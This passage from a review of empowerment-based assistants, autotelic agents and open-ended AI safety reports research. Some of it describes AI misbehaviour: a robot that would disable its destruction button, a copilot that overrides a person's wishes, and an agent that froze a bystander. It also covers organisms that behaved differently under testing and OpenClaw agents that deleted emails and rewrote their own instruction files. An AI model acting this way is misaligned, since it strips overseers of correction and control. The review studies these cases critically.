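They first used a simulated person on a grid, trapped in the centre by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant did not know which square the person wanted to reach. Over 100 trials, the results were:

| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
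|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Guessed between two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed the simulated person's goal failed when they put a block on that goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information. The empowering assistant avoided this error but took longer, so guessing is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

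Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the controls but wasn't given the flags' location. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included an empowerment bonus, compared with 17% when it didn't. They also rated the game significantly easier with the bonus. They reported more control over the lander, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

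Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot instead simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely they spread out. Because the person and the copilot were flying the same craft, this measure could not separate the person's influence from the copilot's. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, preserving the person's options against their wishes.

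Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea practical for more complex settings by measuring "effective empowerment":

E_eff = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ and sₜ are the person's action and the situation at time t, s⁺ is the situation at a random later time, and I is the information that the action carries about the later situation. Unlike the original formula, this one uses the person's actual actions, which a neural network can learn from examples.

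Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment gives little or no weight to options that people rarely use but want to keep, such as a fire exit or a robot's off switch. For example, a working light switch always gives its owner 1 bit of ordinary empowerment, but it gives them 1 bit of effective empowerment only if they turn the lamp on half the time. Their effective empowerment is 0.47 bits if they turn it on 90% of the time, and zero if they always turn it on.

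Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, increasing effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible situations and that every situation stays reachable. Both are strong assumptions, since people don't care about most arrangements of the world and some mistakes are permanent. In experiments with simulated people, the method did better than earlier ones on harder versions of the block puzzle, and it worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

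### Cannell's case for empowering humanity

In his 2022 LessWrong post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell made the much more ambitious proposal that a powerful AI should maximise humanity's empowerment. He started by asking readers what they would like to become in a thousand or a million years, and suspected that nearly everyone would at least want the option of more health, wealth and power.

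The argument applies instrumental convergence to people, who benefit from having more options whatever they turn out to want. An AI could therefore serve their long-term goals without learning what those goals are. This would avoid much of the difficulty that Yudkowsky saw in giving an AI the full detail of human values. Cannell also extended the Hertfordshire group's hypothesis about animals to people. He derived curiosity, fun and the desire for status from empowerment, but made an exception for sexual attraction.

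Readers raised several problems:

- **Enjoyment.** Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up options for pleasure. Cannell agreed that an AI maximising only empowerment would always save the money. He added "almost" to the title for this reason, and thought short-term wishes would be easier to model than long-term ones.
- **Mistakes.** People might use their new power badly. Cannell mostly accepted this, and conceded that an AI which fully shared human values might produce a better future.
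- **Challenge.** An AI that removed every obstacle might also remove what makes some activities worthwhile.
- **Training.** A good goal is no use if training produces a system that pursues something else and deceives people about it.
- **Evolution.** One critic noted that people differ in how much they care about status, partly for genetic reasons. This suggests a separate inborn drive, since status would be useful to nearly everyone.

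Cannell's argument is most convincing for goals so distant that nobody can describe them yet. It is weaker when people's options conflict, because "humanity" then has no single amount of empowerment to maximise. He had not seen the Lunar Lander experiment when he wrote the post, although it had appeared two years earlier and tested a small version of his idea.

### Coding assistants that leave decisions to the user

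Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much and make a decision the programmer wanted to make. The researchers trained theirs to complete only the predictable part:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows, one word or symbol at a time.
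3. Multiply these probabilities together, and stop before the product falls below 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the researchers choose.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the text up to that point.

With η = 0.32, the limit is about 0.8. If the next three symbols have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the running products are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77, so the assistant learns to suggest the first two symbols and leave the third to the programmer. Predictable text reveals little about the future, so writing it gives the programmer little effective empowerment.

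In tests where another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over assistants trained by ordinary imitation. Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people try two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the empowering one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

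The comparison assistant had received no special training, and its suggestions were about twice as long and 60% more frequent, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. The method is also only loosely connected to empowerment, because it never calculates how many outcomes the programmer could bring about. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would produce a general power-seeking agent, but they think their own method carries no such risk.

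A preference after 15 minutes can't show whether an assistant leaves people more capable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that they have meaningful potential to disempower users and suggests that training for short-term satisfaction may be one cause. It recommends assistants that support human empowerment in the everyday sense of helping people act on their own values, and doesn't use Klyubin's formula.

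### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person may disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in small grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost effective empowerment, out of 100 per row.

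| What the assistant could do | Assistant empowers the user | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowering assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. In both layouts, the assistant's reward left out the bystander's interests, though it gave the assistant no reason to harm the bystander.

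In the last row, the empowering assistant does better than the one that guesses the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to remove a source of interference. The empowering assistant's calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it gained less from freezing the bystander. The 27% may therefore depend on that assumption. Under the paper's definition, any loss of influence counts, however slight, so the percentages measure how common the losses were, not how serious.

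The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the empowering assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. With more people, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

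### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer to the question of how much each person counts. They also replace Klyubin's measure, because it ignores whether people can attain goals and how often they make mistakes. One person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all goals g the person might have, and C(g) is the probability of attaining g, reduced for delay. The exponent ζ, which they suggest setting to 2, favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Someone who is sure of attaining any of eight goals has 3 bits. If the chance of attaining four of them drops to one half, the person has log₂(4 + 4 × ¼), or about 2.3 bits.

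The power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09. With ξ = 2, no gain for three people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking a fourth person's last bit. The robot tries to keep P high over time, without forming any beliefs about what people currently want.

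Heitzig and Potham derived the robot's likely behaviour mathematically and have not yet run experiments. The robot would avoid offering so many choices that people make mistakes. If people give a wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask them to confirm an order once before carrying it out. It would also make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. A robot using the original measure would have no reason to do any of this. But their robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate, and it might gain more power than it gave people.

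The robot would usually let people pause it, unless they depended on it heavily or were likely to pause it often. But in most of the cases analysed, it would disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as measured by the formula. This defence is weak, because people are most likely to need the button when the robot's model of their power is wrong, and the robot would use that same model to decide whether the button should work.

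## 2017–2026: Autotelic agents and robots given a purpose

Curiosity bonuses in deep reinforcement learning mostly helped agents with tasks set by a game. Developmental roboticists wanted agents with no set task, and by 2017 many were letting agents choose their own goals. The two communities then began to merge, as roboticists took up neural networks that can learn many goals at once and deep learning researchers borrowed the idea of self-chosen goals. In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues call the resulting field developmental reinforcement learning.

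### Choosing goals instead of actions

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe the basic procedure, which also appeared in a journal in 2022. Oudeyer's 2007 algorithm had used learning progress to choose actions, whereas this one uses it to choose goals. Their example is a wheeled robot that can push a ball around a walled space. Most of the robot's possible movements never touch the ball, and many of the others have the same effect on it, so trying out movements teaches it little. A robot that aims to move the ball somewhere has to concentrate on the movements that matter. The process runs as follows:

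1. **Choose a goal.** The robot picks a target for the ball, such as one metre to the right. It favours the kinds of goal on which it has recently improved most.
2. **Choose a movement.** It finds the movement that past experience suggests will work best from its present position, and spends a limited time looking for a better one.
3. **Try it.** A timer stops the movement if it goes on too long. The robot stores where it started, what it did and what happened.
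4. **Score the attempt.** It calculates how close it came to the goal.
5. **Reuse the attempt.** It can also calculate how well the same attempt would have served any other goal.
6. **Update learning progress.** It compares recent results on this kind of goal with earlier ones, then chooses again.

In the simplest version, the score is

R = exp(−‖d_g − d‖²)

where d_g is the movement of the ball that the robot aimed for and d is what the ball actually did. A perfect attempt scores 1. If the robot aims one metre to the right and the ball rolls one metre to the left, the two are two metres apart and the score is about 0.02. For the goal of pushing the ball one metre to the left, however, the same attempt scores 1. The robot can therefore learn even from goals that it can't reach, such as a target far beyond the walls.

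Forestier and colleagues ran the process on a real humanoid robot, which learned to use one object as a tool for moving another. They found that practising many kinds of goal could teach a difficult skill more efficiently than practising that skill alone. The learning software ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap hobbyist computer. Engineers had supplied the range of possible goals, but the robot started without information about which ones it could achieve.

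### The CURIOUS experiment

The humanoid kept a memory of past movements and searched it for each new goal. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) replaced the memory with a neural network that takes the current situation and goal as inputs. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. It could practise four kinds of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other.

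In a tenth of its attempts, the agent tested itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal. Its competence was its success rate over the latest batch of tests, and its learning progress LP was the change since the batch before. It then chose what to practise with probability

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| / Σ|LP_j|

- p_i is the probability of choosing goals of kind i.
- N is the number of kinds of goal.
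- ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random, so that it keeps checking kinds it has neglected.
- The sum runs over all the kinds of goal.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agent's success rate has recently risen by 30 percentage points at pushing and 10 at lifting, and hasn't changed at the other two skills. It will practise pushing 65% of the time, lifting 25% and each of the others 5%. Because the formula ignores the sign of LP, a fall of 30 points at pushing would have the same effect, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

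In the run plotted in the paper, the agent learned to move its gripper first, then to push, lift and stack. Colas and colleagues compared this curious agent with one that chose kinds of goal at random. They added as many as seven impossible kinds, which involved pushing cubes that moved about out of reach. The curious agent's advantage grew as they added more. In another test, they shifted the agent's perception of one cube partway through training. The curious agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, while the random one took 78,000.

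The unreachable cubes resemble a noisy television, and by following learning progress the agent avoided wasting much time on them. This is good evidence for the method in a small simulated world, but weaker evidence about self-chosen goals in general. Engineers wrote all the kinds of goal and the rules for judging success, so the agent chose only what to practise and when. Colas and colleagues nonetheless contrast their approach, which they sum up as "do whatever you want, but be curious", with agents that do what engineers ask. They describe the hand-written goals as scaffolding and hope that later agents will construct their own.

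### Where a person can intervene

In their survey, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a representation together with an achievement function that scores progress towards the goal. A goal sampler picks the next goal, and the policy picks actions to reach it. A person could intervene at any of these points.

| Part of the agent | Example in the ball-pushing robot | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
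| Goal representation | The positions that the ball could reach | Leave out positions near the stairs |
| Achievement function | The distance between the ball and its target | Lower the score if the robot comes close to a wall |
| Goal sampler | A preference for goals with high learning progress | Replace the robot's choice with a person's |
| Policy | The speed of each wheel | Block or override dangerous movements |

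The goal sampler is the easiest part to override, because the policy works the same way whoever chooses the goal. Colas and colleagues hope that people will eventually test trained agents by setting goals for them. But setting a goal doesn't control how the agent achieves it, so the agent could still break a vase in its way.

People have fewer ways to intervene when agents learn more of these parts. The survey classifies 27 methods, including Go-Explore. In 21 of them, people wrote the achievement function, and in 12 of those they also wrote the goal representation. The agents in the other six learned both. One of these, DIAYN, numbers its skills and earns reward when a second network correctly identifies which skill it is using from the situations it visits. The number doesn't describe the skill, so a person has to watch skill 17 to find out what it does.

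Colas and colleagues note that an autotelic agent's possible behaviours might soon become "intractable for the experimenter", and call this perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents. They discuss it as a difficulty for evaluation, but it also means that the people responsible for an agent cannot test everything it might do. The survey lists more varied and creative goals, better ways of combining skills, and learning from human culture as open challenges, but not safety or human control.

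Like the Sony robot dog, CURIOUS doesn't plan what it will learn later, so it has little reason to resist being switched off between attempts. That could change if agents planned their own learning over long periods. The CURIOUS paper suggests a step in this direction, a second curious agent that would set higher-level goals for the first.

### Teaching an agent that chooses its own goals

Several of the same researchers addressed how self-chosen goals relate to human wishes. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues begin with an imaginary agent that makes every decision without considering people's needs or any ethics, and call it "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose agents that choose their own goals but let teachers influence which goals they can represent and which they choose. The proposal is modelled on guided play, in which an adult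 joins in a child's exploration without dictating it.

One early example, IMAGINE, learns goals from language. A simulated tutor describes what the agent has just done, such as grasping a red rose. The agent turns the description into a goal, learns to recognise when it has achieved that goal, and practises achieving it. It also invents goals by swapping words that appear in similar sentences. An agent that has heard "look at the ball", "look at the vase" and "push the ball" can treat "ball" and "vase" as interchangeable and set itself the goal "push the vase".

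The tutor guides IMAGINE by choosing what to describe, but can't limit it to the goals described. Sigaud and colleagues value the goals it invents because they let it go beyond its tutor. They also note that the tutor never asked IMAGINE to pursue a particular goal, so the experiments did not test whether it would follow instructions.

A later system, GANGSTR, learned to arrange five simulated blocks with help from a tutor program that tracked which arrangements it had discovered. The tutor suggested a goal at the edge of the agent's knowledge and, if the agent succeeded, another goal one block move further on. The researchers tested different shares of tutor-directed practice, from none to all, and a moderate share worked best.

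GANGSTR pursued the tutor's suggestions immediately. Sigaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic and want future agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own. Some agents would then be more teachable than others, as some children are. This would weaken human control over the agents. Their checklist for teachable agents has 19 properties, such as recognising teaching signals and building a model of the tutor, but none concerns whether a person can stop the agent.

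The proposal thus aims more at usefulness and better learning than at human control. Sigaud and colleagues want agents to choose goals that match their users' expectations, and they want ordinary people to be able to teach the agents. But they say the more fundamental reason to make agents teachable is to build AI with human-level intelligence, which may require learning from people. Their evidence concerns how well agents learn from tutor programs, so it doesn't show that a person could persuade an agent to give up a goal.

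In their survey, Colas and colleagues extend the idea from individual teachers to culture. They argue that agents that live among people and learn their language might come to represent goals that matter to society. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) discusses agents that pursue goals in text worlds, where language describes both the surroundings and the goals. Goals expressed in language are easier for people to understand than numbered skills, but they aren't necessarily good, because human culture also contains many descriptions of harmful acts such as theft.

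### Purposes, needs and missions

Roboticists who wanted to put such machines to work had a more practical complaint. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre, Colas et al., 2023) identified one essential property of an open-ended process: it keeps producing things that an observer considers new. A robot that balanced the ball on ever stranger piles of furniture would have this property, but few people would find it useful.

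The European project PILLAR-Robots tries to direct this kind of learning towards what users need. *PILLAR-Robots*, a project description by the Italian cognitive science institute ISTC-CNR, lists three areas for demonstrations: food and farming, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. The project's central idea is "purpose", which Gianluca Baldassarre and his colleagues define in *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) as what designers or users want a robot to learn, do or avoid in any setting.

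The robot's internal versions of these purposes are called desires. Some are needs that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people. Curiosity can also be a need. Other desires are missions, which the robot learns from its users. Each mission leads to different goals in different places. For example, the purpose "one to three fruits in a container" might mean apples in a basket in one kitchen and pears in a bag in another.

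A mission should value outcomes as the user does:

u_M(m) = u_P(f(m))

Here m is an outcome as the robot represents it, f(m) is the corresponding outcome as the user represents it, and u_M and u_P are the values that the mission and the purpose assign. If f is wrong, the robot will pursue the wrong outcomes however skilled it becomes. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that even when the user and robot share the same sentence, they may connect it to different things. For example, a robot that counts tomatoes as fruit could fill the basket with them and record a success.

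Desires can also conflict. The designer can rank them strictly, so that the robot must fully satisfy the need to avoid hurting people before it considers cleaning. Or the robot can trade them off, using weights that change with the situation.

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary household robot that likes smiles and needs to recharge. It learns that people smile when it visits by day but not at night, when they are asleep. Its user then revises its purposes in stages:

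- The user first gives it the purpose of visiting people during the day, worth 1 point. The robot still visits at night, because nothing penalises it for doing so.
- The user then adds the purpose of recharging at night, worth up to 1 point, and a penalty of 10 points for visiting a person at night.
- A night on which the robot both recharges and visits someone now scores −9.

The example is realistic about how people specify goals, since the user notices the missing rule only after the robot has broken it. Correcting the robot afterwards works here because a night-time visit does little harm, the user is watching, and the robot accepts every revision. A robot that planned far ahead to fulfil its current missions would have a reason to stop the user from changing them, just as Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to protect its goal.

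The first version of the paper, from March 2024, treated value alignment as beyond its scope. In April 2025 its writers, roboticists who had started with the problem of aimless exploration, retitled it *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* and put "the Autonomy-Alignment Problem" in the subtitle. The current summary gives the aim as balancing autonomy with human control, and includes safety and ethics among the values that robots should respect.

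*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) presents a working design for part of the idea. The robot converts a user's spoken purpose into text and identifies the objects in front of it. A language model then decides which objects are relevant, and the robot explores those more than the rest. This gives the user a simple way to direct the robot's curiosity, but it has more influence on which objects the robot explores than on how it handles them. For example, a request for help arranging flowers may lead the robot to explore the vase.

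### When misalignment is acceptable

Van Lier and six colleagues, including Richard Duro, who came up with the idea of purpose, and Santucci, who helped develop it, wrote *Acceptable Misalignment*, a preprint from the same project. They argue that no method can fully align an open-ended robot with human values. They consider two approaches, the first of which is to build a robot that is itself a moral agent. They doubt that anyone knows how, and add that an independent moral agent might not share people's values anyway.

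The second approach is to give the robot a set of values. Drawing on alignment research by the philosopher Iason Gabriel and others, they identify four obstacles:

- Not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so somebody has to choose for others.
- A short list of values is open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

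van Lier and colleagues conclude that some misalignment will always remain, and that making it as small as possible isn't enough, because a closely aligned robot could still learn something unacceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground. No design can stop every fall, but the builder can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

They therefore focus on residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after designers have taken precautions. EU law already requires makers of high-risk AI systems to judge this risk acceptable, but doesn't fully define "acceptable". *Acceptable Misalignment* proposes three conditions. First, the risk must be limited, given how likely, severe and reversible the harm is. Frequent small failures may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, but a risk of catastrophe isn't acceptable just because it's unlikely. Second, the risk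 must be justified, which depends on who bears it and whether they had a real choice. Third, the judgement must stay open to revision, since conditions change. For example, hotter summers have led to children burning themselves on playground equipment.

The framework applies these conditions in four stages:

| Stage | Aim | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Make the robot reliable and match its appearance to its abilities | Remove eyes that can't see |
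| Context alignment | Have experts decide where the robot may work and in what role | Adapt the surroundings, improve the robot or refuse to deploy it |
| Normative alignment | Let the robot learn by supervised trial and error in an organisation such as a museum | Phase out harmful behaviour and set limits on what the robot may learn |
| Individual alignment | Let private users teach the robot within those limits | Require licences or insurance, and remove faulty robots |

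The first two stages are meant to keep people able to shut the robot down or return it to a safe state. This is what safety researchers mean by human control, and it goes well beyond the editorial that Santucci co-wrote in 2020. The framework also relies less on the robot's own judgement. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to animals, which don't share human values. People can still live with a dog, for example, because they know roughly what it can and can't do.

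The impossibility argument is sound but proves little about current methods, since alignment can be worth improving even if it can't be perfect. The framework itself requires people to reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible, which will often mean improving alignment. Its more original contribution is the question of who decides when the remaining risk is low enough.

A more serious objection concerns the third stage, which must set limits on the robot's later learning. These limits work only if the robot or some other system can recognise which new behaviours fall outside them. This is a smaller version of the fourth obstacle, the difficulty of encoding values. It may be manageable in a museum, where the rules are much simpler than human values as a whole, but it is harder in private homes, where the robot will meet situations it never met in the museum.

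The comparison with animals also weakens as robots learn more. A dog's body and past behaviour are a good guide to what it will do next year, but a robot with open-ended learning is supposed to keep gaining new skills. Van Lier and colleagues respond by expanding the robot's role gradually and reassessing it at every step. This is sensible for harms that supervisors can see and reverse, but it offers less protection against a robot that behaves differently under supervision, as Ofria's digital organisms did when they evolved to stop reproducing during tests.

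The paper sets aside the possibility that robots might choose their own final objectives or override the ones people assign, which it treats as remote. This omission is reasonable for a museum-guide robot, but this is the risk that concerns safety researchers most in the much more capable agents that some open-ended learning researchers hope to build. The paper also leaves open whether the framework could apply to systems based on language models.

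## 2020–2026: Safety arguments from within open-ended AI research

Some researchers in open-ended learning aim to build a search process that keeps inventing new AI systems, perhaps including one with general intelligence. Several of them have argued that such a process would be unusually hard to control.

### Search without a target

Machine learning usually relies on directed search, in which the designer writes down an objective, such as carrying a ball through a doorway, and the program adjusts one system until it scores well. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that produce many different systems and hopes that some will be useful. For example, the designer might fill a simulated building with robots, keep any robot that does something new, and make altered copies of it. Some copies may eventually carry balls through doorways, although the designer never set that as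 an objective.

The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate the inventiveness of biological evolution in computers. In Tierra, a system from 1991, self-copying programs evolved in a shared memory. The designer supplied only the first program. Parasites that exploited other programs then evolved, followed by parasites that exploited those parasites.

Curiosity research also contributed to open-ended AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts intrinsic motivation and learning progress among the field's early advances, and cites both the Sony robot dog's algorithm and Go-Explore. An open-ended search often seeks new agents in the way a curious agent seeks new experiences, and keeps the agents that differ from everything in its archive.

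### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, who had all worked on Go-Explore, asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether anyone could steer an open-ended search. They described three levels at which goals can diverge, and illustrated them by imagining that someone had wanted biological evolution to produce beneficial intelligence.

| Level | Meaning | In biological evolution |
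|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and other things that helped their ancestors reproduce |

The explicit incentive in directed search is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, whereas in open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. Rewarding reproduction led to human intelligence, but nobody could have predicted that from the rule. If an open-ended search starts producing dangerous agents, its designer therefore has no obvious term in the reward to correct.

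This indirectness makes the usual safety methods harder to apply. Small changes at the start can have large effects much later, so a designer can't easily predict what a new rule will do. Tools for examining neural networks are often built for particular designs, but an open-ended search may produce designs that nobody has seen. Ecoffet and colleagues compare understanding these designs to neuroscience, which has not yet reverse-engineered the brain.

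They see a tension between control and creativity, and illustrate it with two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, which may spread knowledge of how to make biological weapons. The other decides what scientists work on and restricts what they share, so it may never make the discoveries it needs.

Their most unusual argument is that some loss of control may be desirable. Alignment researchers generally consider it dangerous for agents to want something other than what the search rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people value justice, art and love for reasons other than reproduction, and that a society devoted only to reproduction would lose much of what makes life worthwhile. But evolution helped shape the values by which people judge its results, so the human case provides little reason to expect that artificial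 agents whose goals diverge from their incentives would want things that people value. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a highly intelligent agent could pursue a meaningless goal.

It proposes research on several questions:

- **Predictability.** If researchers copy a search partway through and let the copies continue with different random numbers, how far do the results diverge?
- **Steering.** Given an exact description of the desired outcome, can a second program learn which incentives will produce it?
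- **Avoiding disasters.** Can a search find many new ways for a robot to move without ever trying one that crashes into a wall?
- **Transfer.** Do agents that evolved in a crude simulation still behave well in a more accurate one?
- **Morality.** Which conditions led people to evolve moral values, and would artificial agents need similar ones?

Evidence on steering is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The paper reports no experiments of its own and offers "few confident recommendations".

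The alignment community noticed the paper quickly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised it in *Alignment Newsletter #115* and was glad that people were paying attention to safety in this kind of research. He expected the necessary work to look much like the work on deep reinforcement learning, with "differences in difficulty" instead of new kinds of problem. One reader was inclined to agree, and asked whether anything about open-ended search was distinctive. These two responses show that some safety researchers took the paper seriously, though they can't represent the whole community.

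Shah's judgement fits the proposals on interpretability, human oversight and safe exploration, which were already familiar to most of the newsletter's readers. It fits steering less well, because even a designer who knows exactly what result they want may not know how to get it from an open-ended search, as Shah notes in the summary.

### New to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the subject a formal definition. A system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are then:

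- **Novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnable:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose an engineering student watches a program design aircraft and tries to predict later designs. After seeing 10 designs, the student's error might be 3 points for the 20th design and 8 for the 100th. The designs are novel if there is always a later one with a larger error. They are also learnable if every prediction improves as the student sees more designs, with the error for the 100th falling, for example, from 8 to 2 after 90 designs.

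The definition excludes the noisy television. An observer soon learns the statistics of ordinary static, after which nothing about it is new. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each channel is new, but watching the earlier ones doesn't help the observer predict the next.

Learnability is close to learning progress, except that the learner is outside the system. Hughes and colleagues allow any observer but give priority to people, because a superhuman system might have far more memory than people do, and its discoveries might stay learnable to it after people could no longer follow them.

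The eight researchers, all at Google DeepMind, argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended because it would have to keep creating knowledge. A model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, since an observer could eventually learn every pattern in it. They doubt that anyone could collect suitable data in advance, because people seldom record how they arrived at a discovery. They cite existing systems as evidence. The Go program AlphaGo kept finding strategies that were new to experts, but only in one game. AdA, an agent that learned varied tasks in a simulated world, produced little that was new after about a month of training.

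These examples show that limited open-endedness is possible, but they do not show that superhuman AI requires unlimited open-endedness. A system could outperform people at every current task and then stop producing new ideas.

Hughes and colleagues devote a section to risk and treat solving the problems it raises as the "minimum specifications" for a system worth building. They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggest borrowing methods from safe exploration, including penalties for side effects. They also want systems to explain their discoveries and draw people's attention to important ones. They say researchers do not yet know how to direct such a system without ending its open-endedness.

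They argue that safety and usefulness largely coincide. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't supervise it, and the system is no longer open-ended for them by the paper's definition. This gives developers a practical reason to keep people informed. It doesn't protect against harmful discoveries that people do understand, such as a new poison, which the paper lists as a separate danger.

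### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *Position* but demand more caution. Their ICML conference paper revises one that the same five researchers released in 2025. They argue that open-ended agents pose risks different in kind from those of ordinary AI, and that developers must deal with these risks before deploying the agents widely.

The main argument starts from novelty. Because later products become harder to predict, people can't establish at the outset that everything a system will ever produce is safe. If R_t(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from product A, and ε is the most harm they will accept, a safety check fails over time when

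R_t(A_early) ≤ ε but R_t(A_late) > ε

This is a good argument against relying on a single inspection, but a weaker one against continuous supervision, because novelty here means unpredictability to an observer who stopped learning at time t. A student who has seen 90 aircraft designs predicts the 100th better than one who stopped after 10. Unpredictability also doesn't imply harm. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, writing that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment.

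Their practical evidence comes mostly from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act through its users' accounts. In one reported case, an agent's memory filled up, and it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry where users download new skills for the agent.

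These incidents show that agents that change can escape supervision in ordinary use, but not that open-endedness was the cause. A memory failure during an assigned task caused the email deletions, and the paper calls such agents precursors to fully open-ended systems.

The paper also describes an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. It gives examples but no proof. A better monitoring program might make a system safer without slowing it or making its output less original, so the trade-off probably holds only once developers have fully used the available safeguards.

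The proposals are more specific than those of Hughes and colleagues. Monitors that use little compute would screen every product and pass suspicious ones to more capable supervisors. Designers would limit how much complexity could increase from one product to the next, and would repeat safety tests throughout a system's life. Governments would require audits. Another proposal is to have overseers evolve alongside the system they watch, although an open-ended overseer could become as hard to predict as the system itself.

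The paper is unclear about how much restraint it calls for. Its position statement says developers must address the risks "before further development", but its reply to critics says it is not calling for broad constraints on development.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine put several of these questions to a practical test. Zhang and colleagues, who worked at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, among other places, built it with Clune as a senior author. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code was worthwhile. The new system tries the change and measures the result:

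1. Start an archive with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files.
2. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
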